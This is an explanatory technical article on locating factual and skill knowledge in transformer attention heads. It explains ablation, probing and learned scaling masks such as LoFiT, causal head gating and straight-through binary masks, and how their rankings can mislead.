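# Locating factual and hazardous knowledge in attention heads with learned scaling masks

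## Attention heads, stored facts and what it means to localise knowledge

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a trained language model a particular fact, skill or body of knowledge depends on. Researchers want to understand how models work, and also to know where to intervene when correcting a wrong fact or removing knowledge of dangerous biology. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small units that number in the hundreds or thousands in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. One way to examine all the heads together is to attach a trainable multiplier to each and see which multipliers matter for a given behaviour. The set of multipliers is called a mask.

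Given the words "The capital of France is", a model such as Llama 3.1 8B continues with "Paris". All 1,024 of its attention heads run for every word it produces, though most presumably make little difference to this one. Which heads the answer needs depends on how "need" is defined and on what replaces a head when an experimenter removes it. Even if the answer needs a particular head, the model may not store the fact there.

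### Inside a transformer layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to each vector. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey, set this out in equations which, without the normalisation steps, come down to

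$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m^{\ell}$ is what its MLP adds. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward part of the layer and works on each position separately. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Because layers only ever add to it, a contribution from layer 3 is still part of the sum in layer 30, unless something in between cancels it.

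Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. At position $t$, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with a "key" vector from each position up to and including $t$, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of another set of vectors, the "values":

$$z_h(t) = \sum_{j} A_h(t,j)\, v_h(j)$$

This average is the head output. Some authors, including Zheng and colleagues, also count the next step as part of the head, in which the layer's output projection, a matrix $W_O$, converts the outputs of all its heads into a vector of the right size for the residual stream. Each head has its own slice of the matrix, so head $h$ contributes $W_{O,h}\, z_h(t)$, and the attention term $a^{\ell}$ is the sum of these contributions. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber,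 2026) uses this per-head form for its measurements.

The additive form makes it easy to experiment on single heads. Multiplying $z_h$ by zero removes only that head's term from the layer's sum, and multiplying it by one half halves the term. Neither operation changes the model's weights.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists six models with between 512 and 1,920 attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 (32 layers of 32 heads) and Qwen 2.5 7B has 784 (28 layers of 28). In all six, heads are divided into groups, and the heads in each group share key and value matrices and differ only in their queries. Two heads in the same group therefore use the same value vectors, so a count of 1,024 somewhat overstates the number of independent units.

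### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of factual recall comes largely from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J. In "The capital of France is", the subject is "France", the relation is "capital of", and the model predicts what comes next at the final position, "is". As the early layers process "France", their MLPs add many attributes of the country to its vector, including Paris. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final position. Attention heads in later layers then pick out the attribute that fits the relation and carry it from the subject to the final position.

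*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the lookup step with the name Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", an MLP's weights connect the combined feature "Michael Jordan" to features such as playing basketball, so the MLP adds the fact to the vector whenever the name appears.

The evidence for the account comes from blocking parts of the computation. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens at earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. They also measured what share of the words ranked highest by the subject's vector were related to the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The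 later heads also raise the answer's rank. For 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the attention update in at least one layer had the final answer as its top word, but the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

If this is right, a head can be necessary for the answer "Paris" without holding any information about France in its weights. The same head might carry "Tokyo" when the prompt is about Japan. Switching it off would stop the answer but leave the MLP weights that link France to Paris unchanged, and another form of question might still retrieve the fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) designed a method of removing facts to address this problem. They changed only the MLPs that perform the lookup, reasoning that an adversary could find another way to extract whatever remained in the residual stream.

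Some attention heads appear to store facts as well as extract them. Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and in 39% in GPT-J, some head's own weights mapped the subject to the attribute. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2. The method interprets a head's weights through the model's vocabulary, which only approximates what the head does with real inputs, but the evidence is enough to rule out the claim that heads never store facts.

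A single head does not have to produce the answer alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes subject heads, which attend to the subject and extract its attributes whether or not they fit the question, and relation heads, which attend to the relation and promote a range of suitable answers with no preference for the right one. Mixed heads do both. For a prompt about which sport an athlete plays, the model scores the right sport highest because the contributions of several of these heads add up.

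Model families also differ. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the familiar reliance on early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. Their interventions gave conflicting results in the Qwen-based models. Restoring the attention activations in a corrupted run had a large effect, but corrupting those same activations had very little, so they relied on a stronger knockout to settle the matter. The four models in the main results are also small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The findings perhaps justify little more than caution in applying conclusions about Llama's heads to Qwen.

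Redundancy also complicates localisation. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers through which a subject's vector must pass before the model can give the right answer. One layer was rarely enough. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding before the first layer. When they let the search run deeper into the model, they found a different set that also worked for about 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. They tested whole layers, not individual heads, and could not tell whether the model normally uses these alternative routes. But if an alternative route exists, disabling one part of the main route may leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the part plays no role.

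### Three tests of a located part

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) applies three tests to a located part of a model. The part is *necessary* if removing it destroys the behaviour, *sufficient* if it can restore the behaviour, and *specific* if intervening on it affects little else.

To test sufficiency, researchers run the model on the ordinary prompt and save the activations of the part being tested. They then run the model on a prompt where placeholder characters replace "France", so the prompt no longer identifies the country, and insert the saved activations. If the model still outputs "Paris", the part carried enough information to produce that answer.

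An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a toy model correctly answers three questions: the capital of France, the capital of Japan, and 7 plus 5. One MLP links each country to its capital. Heads B and C each copy the capital from the country's token to the final position, and either head is enough on its own. Head A, in the first layer, does something that every prompt requires, such as marking where the text begins.

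| Part | Effect of switching it off | Effect of restoring it when the country's name is missing | Necessary for "Paris"? | Sufficient? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | All three answers fail | "Paris" does not return | Yes | No | No |
| Head B | Nothing changes | "Paris" returns | No | Yes | Yes, but only because nothing changes |
| Heads B and C together | Both capitals fail; the sum survives | "Paris" returns | Yes | Yes | Compared with arithmetic, yes; compared with Japan, no |

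The last row matters most for reading real studies, because whether a part counts as specific depends on what the experimenter compares it with. A comparison with arithmetic is much easier to pass than a comparison with another capital. B and C together also do well on the tests, although the capitals are stored in the MLP.

Real models contain parts like head A. When Bair and colleagues zeroed one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on mathematics, 63 on coding and 38 on general benchmarks. The head is necessary for mathematics, but since the other scores also fell, this is weak evidence that its role is specific to mathematics. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same problem with larger sets of parts. Across six tasks and five models, they used a standard scoring method to identify the heads and MLP blocks behind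 each task. Removing a task's own set reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets shared most of their MLP blocks, so these results are weaker evidence against claims about heads alone than they might seem.

Some studies use "sufficient" more strictly, to mean that a part can do the job with most of the model switched off. Bair and colleagues tested the heads they had found for particular skills this way. Performance was poor, and they describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient. Elhelo and colleagues use a less strict test, in which the rest of the model keeps running and can contribute. They point out that a part can pass this test without encoding the whole fact.

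### Reading, depending and editing

Claims that a fact "is in" some part of a model can mean three separate things.

Localising a fact can mean finding where in a model it can be read. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Popovič and Färber trained probes on the contributions of individual heads in Llama 3.1 8B. With five examples of each relation, the probes were about 91% accurate at identifying which of five relations a sentence expressed. They caution that tracing a probe's decision back to particular heads explains the probe, not the model's computation. The model may not use the information the probe detects.

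Localising knowledge in part of a model can mean showing that the model's behaviour depends on that part. Ablation measures this dependence by disabling the part, while causal tracing does the reverse, restoring single activations in a corrupted run. Most claims about masks are about this kind of dependence.

Saying that a fact is localised in part of a model can also mean that changing that part's weights changes the fact and nothing else. This is a stronger claim, and it is the one that someone editing a model wants to be true. In the toy model, a probe could read "Paris" from the output of head B, and the answer depends on heads B and C together. But altering those two heads to produce "Rome" would probably spoil the answer for Japan as well. Changing only the answer for France requires editing the weights for France in the MLP. Evidence for one of the three claims gives some reason to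 investigate the others, but it does not establish them.

### What switching a head off does to a model

Ablation, or knockout, means switching a component off and measuring what the model can no longer do. To simulate a head's absence, researchers commonly set its output to zero, but this state almost certainly never occurred in training. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it always averages over some tokens and adds a vector to the residual stream, and later layers have adapted to that.

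*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two terms, $z = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over a reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the prompt. Zeroing removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$, which removes only the variation. On this view, a large effect from zeroing is evidence that the model depends on the head being present, but it does not show what the head contributes to a particular answer.

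*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation keeps the model closer to its usual activations but deletes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt asks for a capital, mean ablation doesn't remove the information that the question is about capitals.

The effect measured by ablating a component depends partly on the value that replaces its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input. *Spoofing* happens when the replacement distorts what later layers compute, either because it resembles the output for some other input or because it conflicts with the rest of the residual stream. Any constant replacement deletes the same information, since a constant carries no information about the input. They therefore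 trained the least damaging constant for each component and attributed any damage beyond that to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median head or MLP block, the best constant did 11% of the damage that zeroing did and 33% of the damage that mean ablation did.

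That striking figure comes from a small model and one artificial task, and it describes the typical component. Bair and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation on the five heads that mattered most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Zero ablation lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. This result and the earlier figure are probably both right. The choice of replacement may change little for a head that matters a great deal to a task, but it could decide the ranking among the many heads with small effects. A learned multiplier that reaches zero does exactly what zero ablation does, so masks have the same problem.

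Spoofing makes a head look more important than it is, but other effects can hide a head's importance. Earlier studies reviewed by Hochman and colleagues found "backup heads" that take over a function only after the main heads are removed. They also found a more general self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one. Testing one head at a time also misses duplicates like heads B and C.

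A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous because the model may have lost either the fact or the ability to answer questions of that form. Elhelo and colleagues try to distinguish the two. For multiple-choice questions, they search for parts of the model whose removal lowers the probability of the right answer to chance level and raises the probabilities of the wrong options to match, so that the model still answers, but wrongly.

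### Facts, skills and hazardous knowledge

In these experiments, a fact is usually a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris). Each fact has one right answer and obvious comparisons, which in this example include the capitals of other countries, other facts about France, and the same fact in a different task format, such as a true-or-false statement. This allows demanding tests of specificity.

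Skills are harder to define. Bair and colleagues use "capability" for behaviour that does not rely solely on factual knowledge or memorisation, such as mathematical reasoning, coding, rhyming and swearing. Experimenters measure a skill by average performance over many prompts with different answers. This average mainly reflects the parts of the model that help with all of those prompts, and a part that matters for only one barely affects it. Finding that a skill depends on a few heads is therefore no evidence that single facts do too.

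Knowledge is hazardous because of what a person could do with it, which does not imply that it shares a common mechanism inside the model. It includes single facts, procedures and a good deal of ordinary science. Researchers usually measure it with multiple-choice questions, such as those in the WMDP benchmark, which cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A part of the model could affect the score because it holds relevant knowledge, supports biology in general, or handles multiple-choice questions. The standard is also higher than for a harmless fact such as the capital of France. If the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from a determined user, stopping the model from giving the answer in one format is not enough while the information stays in its weights.

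## How scaling factors are learned for each head and turned into a ranking

Knocking out a head multiplies its output by 0, and leaving it alone is the same as multiplying its output by 1. An experimenter who writes this multiplier into the formula can measure how a small change in it affects the model's loss (its error on a set of examples), or can let training set its value. Both approaches cover every head at once. Methods differ in whether a multiplier can exceed 1, what the loss rewards and how the penalty works, and each of these choices can change which heads rank highest.

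### Head pruning in 2019

Researchers first used such multipliers for pruning, or removing parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave every head a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 for an intact head and 0 for a removed one. They removed heads one at a time from the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. Only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those eight individually improved the translations. Michel and colleagues called most heads redundant given the rest of the model, but if two heads do the same job, the model may still need one of them.

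To decide which heads to remove together, they scored each head by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The score $I_h$ is the absolute slope of the loss on example $x$ as the head's strength changes, averaged over examples. One forward and one backward pass per example give the scores of all heads, whereas knockouts need a separate run for each head. When heads were removed in order of increasing $I_h$, about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in the early language model BERT, could be removed before performance fell noticeably. Ordering the heads by single knockouts gave worse results.

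The slope describes the effect of small changes to a head's scaling factor, but pruning takes the head from full strength to zero. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which uses the same score, gives an upper bound on the damage from masking heads. The bound has a term built from the slopes and a quadratic remainder, and the method minimises the slope term. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how much the slope changes between full strength and zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) extended the score to components other than heads, and to replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of zeroing them.

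Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained the multipliers instead. They gave each head a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, the same for every sentence, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A fixed penalty for every head left on gives training no gradient to follow, because the number of heads changes in jumps. One method therefore makes each head's gate random during training and penalises the probability that the gate is not zero. The gate's distribution puts nonzero probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1, and nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed. An English-to-Russian model that kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

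That is far more pruning than Michel and colleagues managed. The models and the sets of heads differ, but one likely reason is that Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights along with the gates, so the ten surviving heads could take over work from the other 38. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, to stop functions from moving there. Retraining is sensible for making a model smaller, but it is a problem for localisation because the surviving heads may do things in the retrained model that they did not do in the original. The later methods described below freeze all the weights.

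### The LoFiT procedure

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, wanted a cheap way of adapting a language model to a task by changing only a few heads. Their method, LoFiT (localised fine-tuning), begins by choosing the heads:

1. Freeze all the model's weights.
2. Give each head $h$ a vector $A_h$ with as many components as the head output, and replace the head output $z_h$ at every token position with
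$$(1 + A_h) \odot z_h$$
where $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. (This $A_h$ is a new vector, unrelated to the attention weights.) At $A_h = 0$ the head is unchanged. Training starts from tiny random values.
3. Train all the $A_h$ together on a few hundred labelled examples, minimising the prediction loss plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the components.
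4. Score each head by the norm of its vector, $S(h) = \lVert A_h \rVert$.
5. Keep the $K$ heads with the highest scores.

Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads, each with a 128-component output, so the procedure learns 131,072 scaling factors. The training sets were small: 134 questions for MQuAKE, which tests reasoning from an altered fact; 300 for CLUTRR, which tests inferences about family relationships; and 326 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For TruthfulQA, the loss compared pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, because earlier work had found ordinary training on the correct answers ineffective. In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues kept 32 of the model's heads, about 3%.

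Yin and colleagues then discarded the scaling factors. The adapted model instead adds a different set of trained vectors to the outputs of the chosen heads. They also tried choosing heads by the size of these vectors, but this worked less well. They suggest this is because scaling can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces, which leaves less room for overfitting than adding something new.

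The norm discards the sign of each component. If training sets every component of one head's vector to 0.1 and every component of another's to −0.1, it has amplified the first head and damped the second, but both get the same score. A third head with a mixture of 0.1 and −0.1 also gets that score, although training has changed the direction of its output more than its strength. By contrast, the lasso regression on random knockouts in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) gives each head a signed coefficient. The norm can also combine many small changes into a large score. If it is the Euclidean norm, a head with all 128 components at 0.05 scores 0.57 and outranks a head with one component at 0.5 and the rest at zero.

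The length of training also affects the scores. For CLUTRR on Llama 2-7B, Yin and colleagues trained for about 190 updates (five passes through the data in batches of eight) with a learning rate of 0.0005. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a number by no more than roughly the learning rate in one update, which means few components can have moved much further than 0.1 from zero. For MQuAKE, with fewer updates and a higher learning rate, the same estimate gives about 0.4. The scores therefore describe fairly small adjustments, far from switching a head off. AdamW also divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move a component about as far as a large one. A score from a short run therefore probably reflects both how consistently the examples push a component in one direction and how much the component matters.

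### What the L1 penalty does to the factors

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with one number per head. Suppose that the loss for each factor $a$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a - a^*)^2 + 0.2\,|a|$$

where $a^*$ is the value that would be best without a penalty. For positive $a$ the slope is $a - a^* + 0.2$, which is zero at $a = a^* - 0.2$. The penalty thus moves each factor 0.2 closer to zero, and a factor that would cross zero stops there. The table compares this with a squared penalty of $0.1a^2$, which divides every factor by 1.2.

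| Best value without a penalty | With the L1 penalty | With the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

Only the L1 penalty produces an exact zero. The squared penalty charges almost nothing for a very small factor, whereas the L1 penalty charges the same rate from the start, so a factor leaves zero only if the slope of the loss there is steeper than the penalty. The L1 penalty also exaggerates differences. Without a penalty the largest factor is less than three times the next largest, and with it the ratio is six to one. A steep ranking is therefore partly a product of the method. (In practice AdamW tends to leave small factors close to zero, not exactly at it. LoFiT does not need exact zeros, since it ranks heads by size.)

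In this example the order of the heads stays the same, but only because the loss is equally sensitive to every factor. If two heads have different sensitivities, the order can change. Suppose each head's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,(a - a^*)^2$, with $a^* = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$ for head P, and $a^* = 0.3$ and $c = 4$ for head Q. Moving the factor from 0 to its best value lowers the loss by 0.064 for P and 0.18 for Q, so Q is more useful to adjust. Without a penalty, P ranks first, at 0.8 against 0.3. An L1 penalty of 0.2 pulls each factor towards zero by up to $0.2/c$, which takes P to 0 and Q to 0.25, so Q ranks first. With a penalty of 0.005, P ranks first again, at 0.775 against about 0.30. The weight $\lambda$ can therefore change the order of the heads as well as how many have nonzero factors. Yin and colleagues chose it by grid search, separately for each model and task, from values between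 0.0005 and 0.005. Those values can't be compared with the penalties in these toy examples, where the scale of the loss is arbitrary.

In LoFiT, the slope at zero for component $i$ of a head's vector is the sum over token positions of $z_{h,i}$ times the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_{h,i}$, averaged over the training examples. Adding these slopes over a head's components gives the slope for a single multiplier on the whole head, the quantity inside the absolute value in Michel and colleagues' score. But they took the absolute value for each example before averaging, and found this crucial because positive and negative contributions otherwise cancel. A fitted factor keeps the sign and is the same for all examples, so these contributions do cancel. If turning a head up helps on half of the examples and hurts equally on the other half, $I_h$ is large but the fitted factor stays near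 zero. When the questions cover many different facts, this could easily hide a head that matters a great deal to each of them.

### Heads that do the same job

Now suppose that two heads are interchangeable, so that the loss depends only on the sum of their factors:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2 + 0.2\,(|a_1| + |a_2|)$$

If neither factor is negative, the penalty also depends only on the sum, and the total cost is lowest, at 0.18, when the sum is 0.8. Every split of 0.8 is equally good. The factors could be 0.8 and 0, or 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 each, and a ranking could put either head first. (A split such as 1.0 and −0.2 has the same sum but costs more, because the penalty counts the negative part too.)

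The learned factors depend on their starting values. Plain gradient descent changes both heads' factors by the same amount as long as both are positive, so the difference between them stays constant. Factors that start at 0.5 and 0 end at 0.65 and 0.15, while factors that both start very close to zero end nearly equal. This may be one reason why LoFiT's tiny starting values work well. Yin and colleagues report that the method is robust to the random seed with these values.

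Splitting the factor evenly between two duplicate heads can leave both out of the top $K$. A head with the same function but no duplicate would get a factor of 0.8, while each of the pair gets only 0.4. If the cut-off lies between those values, both duplicates are left out, even though adjusting their shared function would be just as useful as adjusting the single head's.

Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose head 2 is 1% more effective than head 1, so that the loss depends on $a_1 + 1.01\,a_2$. There is now one best solution, which gives head 2 about 0.79 and head 1 exactly 0. A slightly different sample of training examples could reverse both the 1% advantage and the ranking.

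The mathematics is well understood for linear regression with an L1 penalty (the lasso). Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. When there are many, they make the same predictions and have the same total penalty, and no variable's coefficient is positive in one solution and negative in another. But the solutions can use different variables. In an example with ten variables and five observations, two standard algorithms found different solutions, one using four variables and the other only three of those four. Tibshirani also shows how to compute the range of values each coefficient can take, which identifies the variables that every solution includes.

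The lasso can have several solutions only when some variables are redundant, as they must be when variables outnumber observations. LoFiT is an extreme case, with 131,072 factors and 134 MQuAKE questions. Tibshirani proves that the lasso solution is still almost always unique if the data vary continuously. This makes exact ties unlikely, but near ties can still occur. These guarantees do not carry over to a transformer, because its loss, unlike the lasso's, is not convex and can have many separate low points. Researchers therefore have to refit the mask from several random starts and see which heads keep appearing.

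### Fitting gates in both directions

LoFiT's score cannot distinguish a head that helps from one that interferes. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method designed to do so. It multiplies each head's output by its own gate $G_h$, between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. The model's weights stay frozen, and the training data can be any text with a part to predict. Because there are so few gates to fit, training takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

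Minimising prediction loss alone doesn't reliably distinguish heads that help with a task from heads that don't affect it. Training moves a head's gate towards 1 if the head helps and towards 0 if it interferes, but leaves the gate near its starting value if the head makes no difference. A gate near 1 at the end of training could therefore belong to a helpful head or to an irrelevant one that started there. Adding pressure in a single direction doesn't resolve this. Irrelevant heads end up at 1 with the helpful heads if the pressure is towards 1, and at 0 with the interfering heads if it is towards 0.

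Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates under both kinds of pressure. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first sum is the ordinary prediction loss for target text $y$ after prompt $x$. In the other sum, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$, which turns any number $l$, called a logit, into a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse, $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$, gives the logit that produces the gate value $G_h$. A positive $\lambda$ rewards large logits and so pushes gates towards 1, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep its effect weak, so that the prediction loss outweighs it wherever a head matters.

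They begin with $\lambda = 0$. From the resulting gates they run one fit with positive $\lambda$, which gives $G^+$, and another with negative $\lambda$, which gives $G^-$. Because both start from the same place, differences between them should come from the pressure and not from different random starts. Each head then gets three scores:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of switching the head off |
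|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.97$ and $G^- = 0.04$ scores 0.04 for facilitation, 0.03 for interference and 0.93 for irrelevance. These formulas come from the paper's table. The paper's running text swaps $G^+$ and $G^-$ in the irrelevance score, which would make it close to zero for this head. The swapped score is large only when a head's gate closes when training pushes it to open and opens when training pushes it to close. Nam and colleagues say this combination is rare and may reflect interactions between heads.

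A head's facilitation score is the value of its gate in a model where many other gates have closed, so it indicates whether the task needs the head once most dispensable heads have gone. Take the duplicate heads B and C from the toy model in the previous section. As the fitting pushes gates towards 0, one of the two can close without harming performance, but the task then needs the other head, so its gate stays open. One fit might label B facilitating and C irrelevant, and the next might do the reverse. Nam and colleagues recognise that the label depends on which sufficient set of heads a fit happens to find. They repeat the fitting with at least ten random seeds, and in some analyses take each head's highest facilitation score over all the runs, which shows whether the head ever belongs to such a set.

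Another variant fits one mask to two datasets by minimising the loss on one version of a task minus the loss on another, so that the gates preserve performance on the first version and disrupt it on the second. In the paper's example, the task is to produce a word's opposite, and the prompt either states the instruction or only gives examples. Both versions require knowledge of opposites, so a mask that disables only one should identify heads involved in working out what the task is, rather than heads that both versions use.

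### Masks made of zeros and ones

A gate of 0.6 is hard to interpret because it runs a head at partial strength, which never happened during the model's original training. Other researchers therefore fit masks whose entries are only 0 or 1. These masks are difficult to train because training uses slopes to decide how to adjust each logit. If a multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 as a logit crosses a threshold, its slope with respect to the logit is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives no information about which way to adjust the logit.

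The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave it this name and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The model runs with the hard value, but the gradient calculation treats the threshold as if it were not there. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, write it as

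$$m = \big[\mathbb{1}(s > 0.5) - s\big]_{\text{detach}} + s$$

where $s$ is the output of a sigmoid and "detach" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. In the forward pass the two copies of $s$ cancel, leaving 0 or 1. In the backward pass only the final $s$ counts, and $s$ has a smooth slope.

Suppose a head's logit is 0.4. The sigmoid gives 0.60, so the head is on. Suppose also that the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier is 0.5, so a smaller multiplier would lower the loss. The estimator multiplies this slope by the slope of the sigmoid, 0.24, and with a learning rate of 1 the logit drops by 0.12 to 0.28. The head is still on, so the model behaves exactly as before. If the loss slope stays at 0.5, the next three updates lower the logit to 0.16, 0.03 and −0.09, and the last of these switches the head off. The logit in effect accumulates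 the evidence for and against the head across updates.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "straight-through" has more than one meaning. Some authors replace the threshold with a constant slope, and others derive the estimator from a probabilistic model of a unit that is randomly on or off. Bayazit and colleagues' formula includes the slope of the sigmoid, but Bengio and colleagues got better results without it.

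The gradient is an approximation in every version of the method. Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased. It has the right sign with one layer of on-off units, but this is not guaranteed with several layers. For a mask on heads, the approximation resembles the one in the 2019 pruning score, because it uses the slope of the loss at full strength to estimate the effect of switching the head off. The method still tends to work in practice. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), for example, reports effective optimisation in a different field despite the bias. Researchers can also check a finished mask directly by running the model with it.

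Bayazit and colleagues add random noise to each logit during training, so that an entry with logit $l$ is on in a fraction $\sigma(l)$ of the training steps. An entry with a logit near zero therefore keeps switching, and the loss is computed with it on in some steps and off in others. Their sparsity penalty is the average of $\sigma(l)$, which equals the expected share of entries that are on.

Their masks cover individual weights or neurons in GPT-2 models, not attention heads, and an entry that is switched on marks a weight or neuron to remove. The loss favours masks whose removal leaves the model close to guessing on a chosen set of facts. It also penalises any change in the model's predictions about other facts and in ordinary text. Elhelo and colleagues adapted this approach to heads and MLP neurons, and built their tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity into the loss. In their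 masks, 0 means removed, so the L1 penalty applies to $1 - m$, which marks the selected parts.

A mask trained to remove knowledge treats duplicate heads differently from one trained to preserve it. To stop the toy model from answering "Paris", a mask has to switch off both B and C. A removal mask can therefore, in principle, find pairs that single knockouts miss, but training may have trouble finding them because the slope for each head alone may be close to zero while both are on.

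Elhelo and colleagues normalised the penalty separately for heads and MLP neurons, because the models they studied have roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads. Selecting one head therefore adds about as much to the penalty as selecting a hundred neurons. This weighting is reasonable, but it partly determines how far the mask attributes a fact to heads or to neurons.

Many other settings affect which mask a study reports. *EXCISE* (2026) trained masks over heads to make models resist distracting sentences in medical questions, with one penalty for removing heads and another for changing the answers to undistracted questions. The search covered three learning rates and two penalty weights, and saved up to 130 candidate masks per model. The study planned to pick the best candidate that kept accuracy on undistracted questions within two points of the original model's, but only one of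 the five models had such a candidate, and the other four needed a looser rule. As a control, the study compared each chosen mask with five random masks that removed the same number of heads from each layer, and the chosen mask did better than all five. This control tests whether it matters which heads are removed within each layer, but not whether a different candidate would have removed different heads.

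### What a high score means

In LoFiT, a head's score reflects how far training moved its output to reduce the training loss. Yin and colleagues interpret a large score to mean that the head needs a stronger intervention. The score measures how useful it is to adjust the head, which can differ sharply from how much the model depends on it. Suppose a head already works at the best strength for a task, so that the loss is $5a^2$, where $a$ is the scaling factor. The fitted factor is 0 and the head ranks last, yet switching it off ($a = -1$) raises the loss by 5. A head that only interferes with the task might have a best value of −1 and rank first. Causal head gating would classify the first head as facilitating and the second as interfering, because its gates are designed to show which heads the task can do without.

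The usefulness of an adjustment also depends on the objective. LoFiT trains the model to give answers that it often doesn't already give. In the MQuAKE examples, the prompt begins with "Imagine that" and states an altered fact, which the model must then use to answer a related question. A head could score highly by helping the model use the statement in the prompt, even if it has no connection to where the original fact is stored. In the TruthfulQA examples, the model may well have learned both the truth and the misconception, and a high-scoring head could affect which one the model gives.

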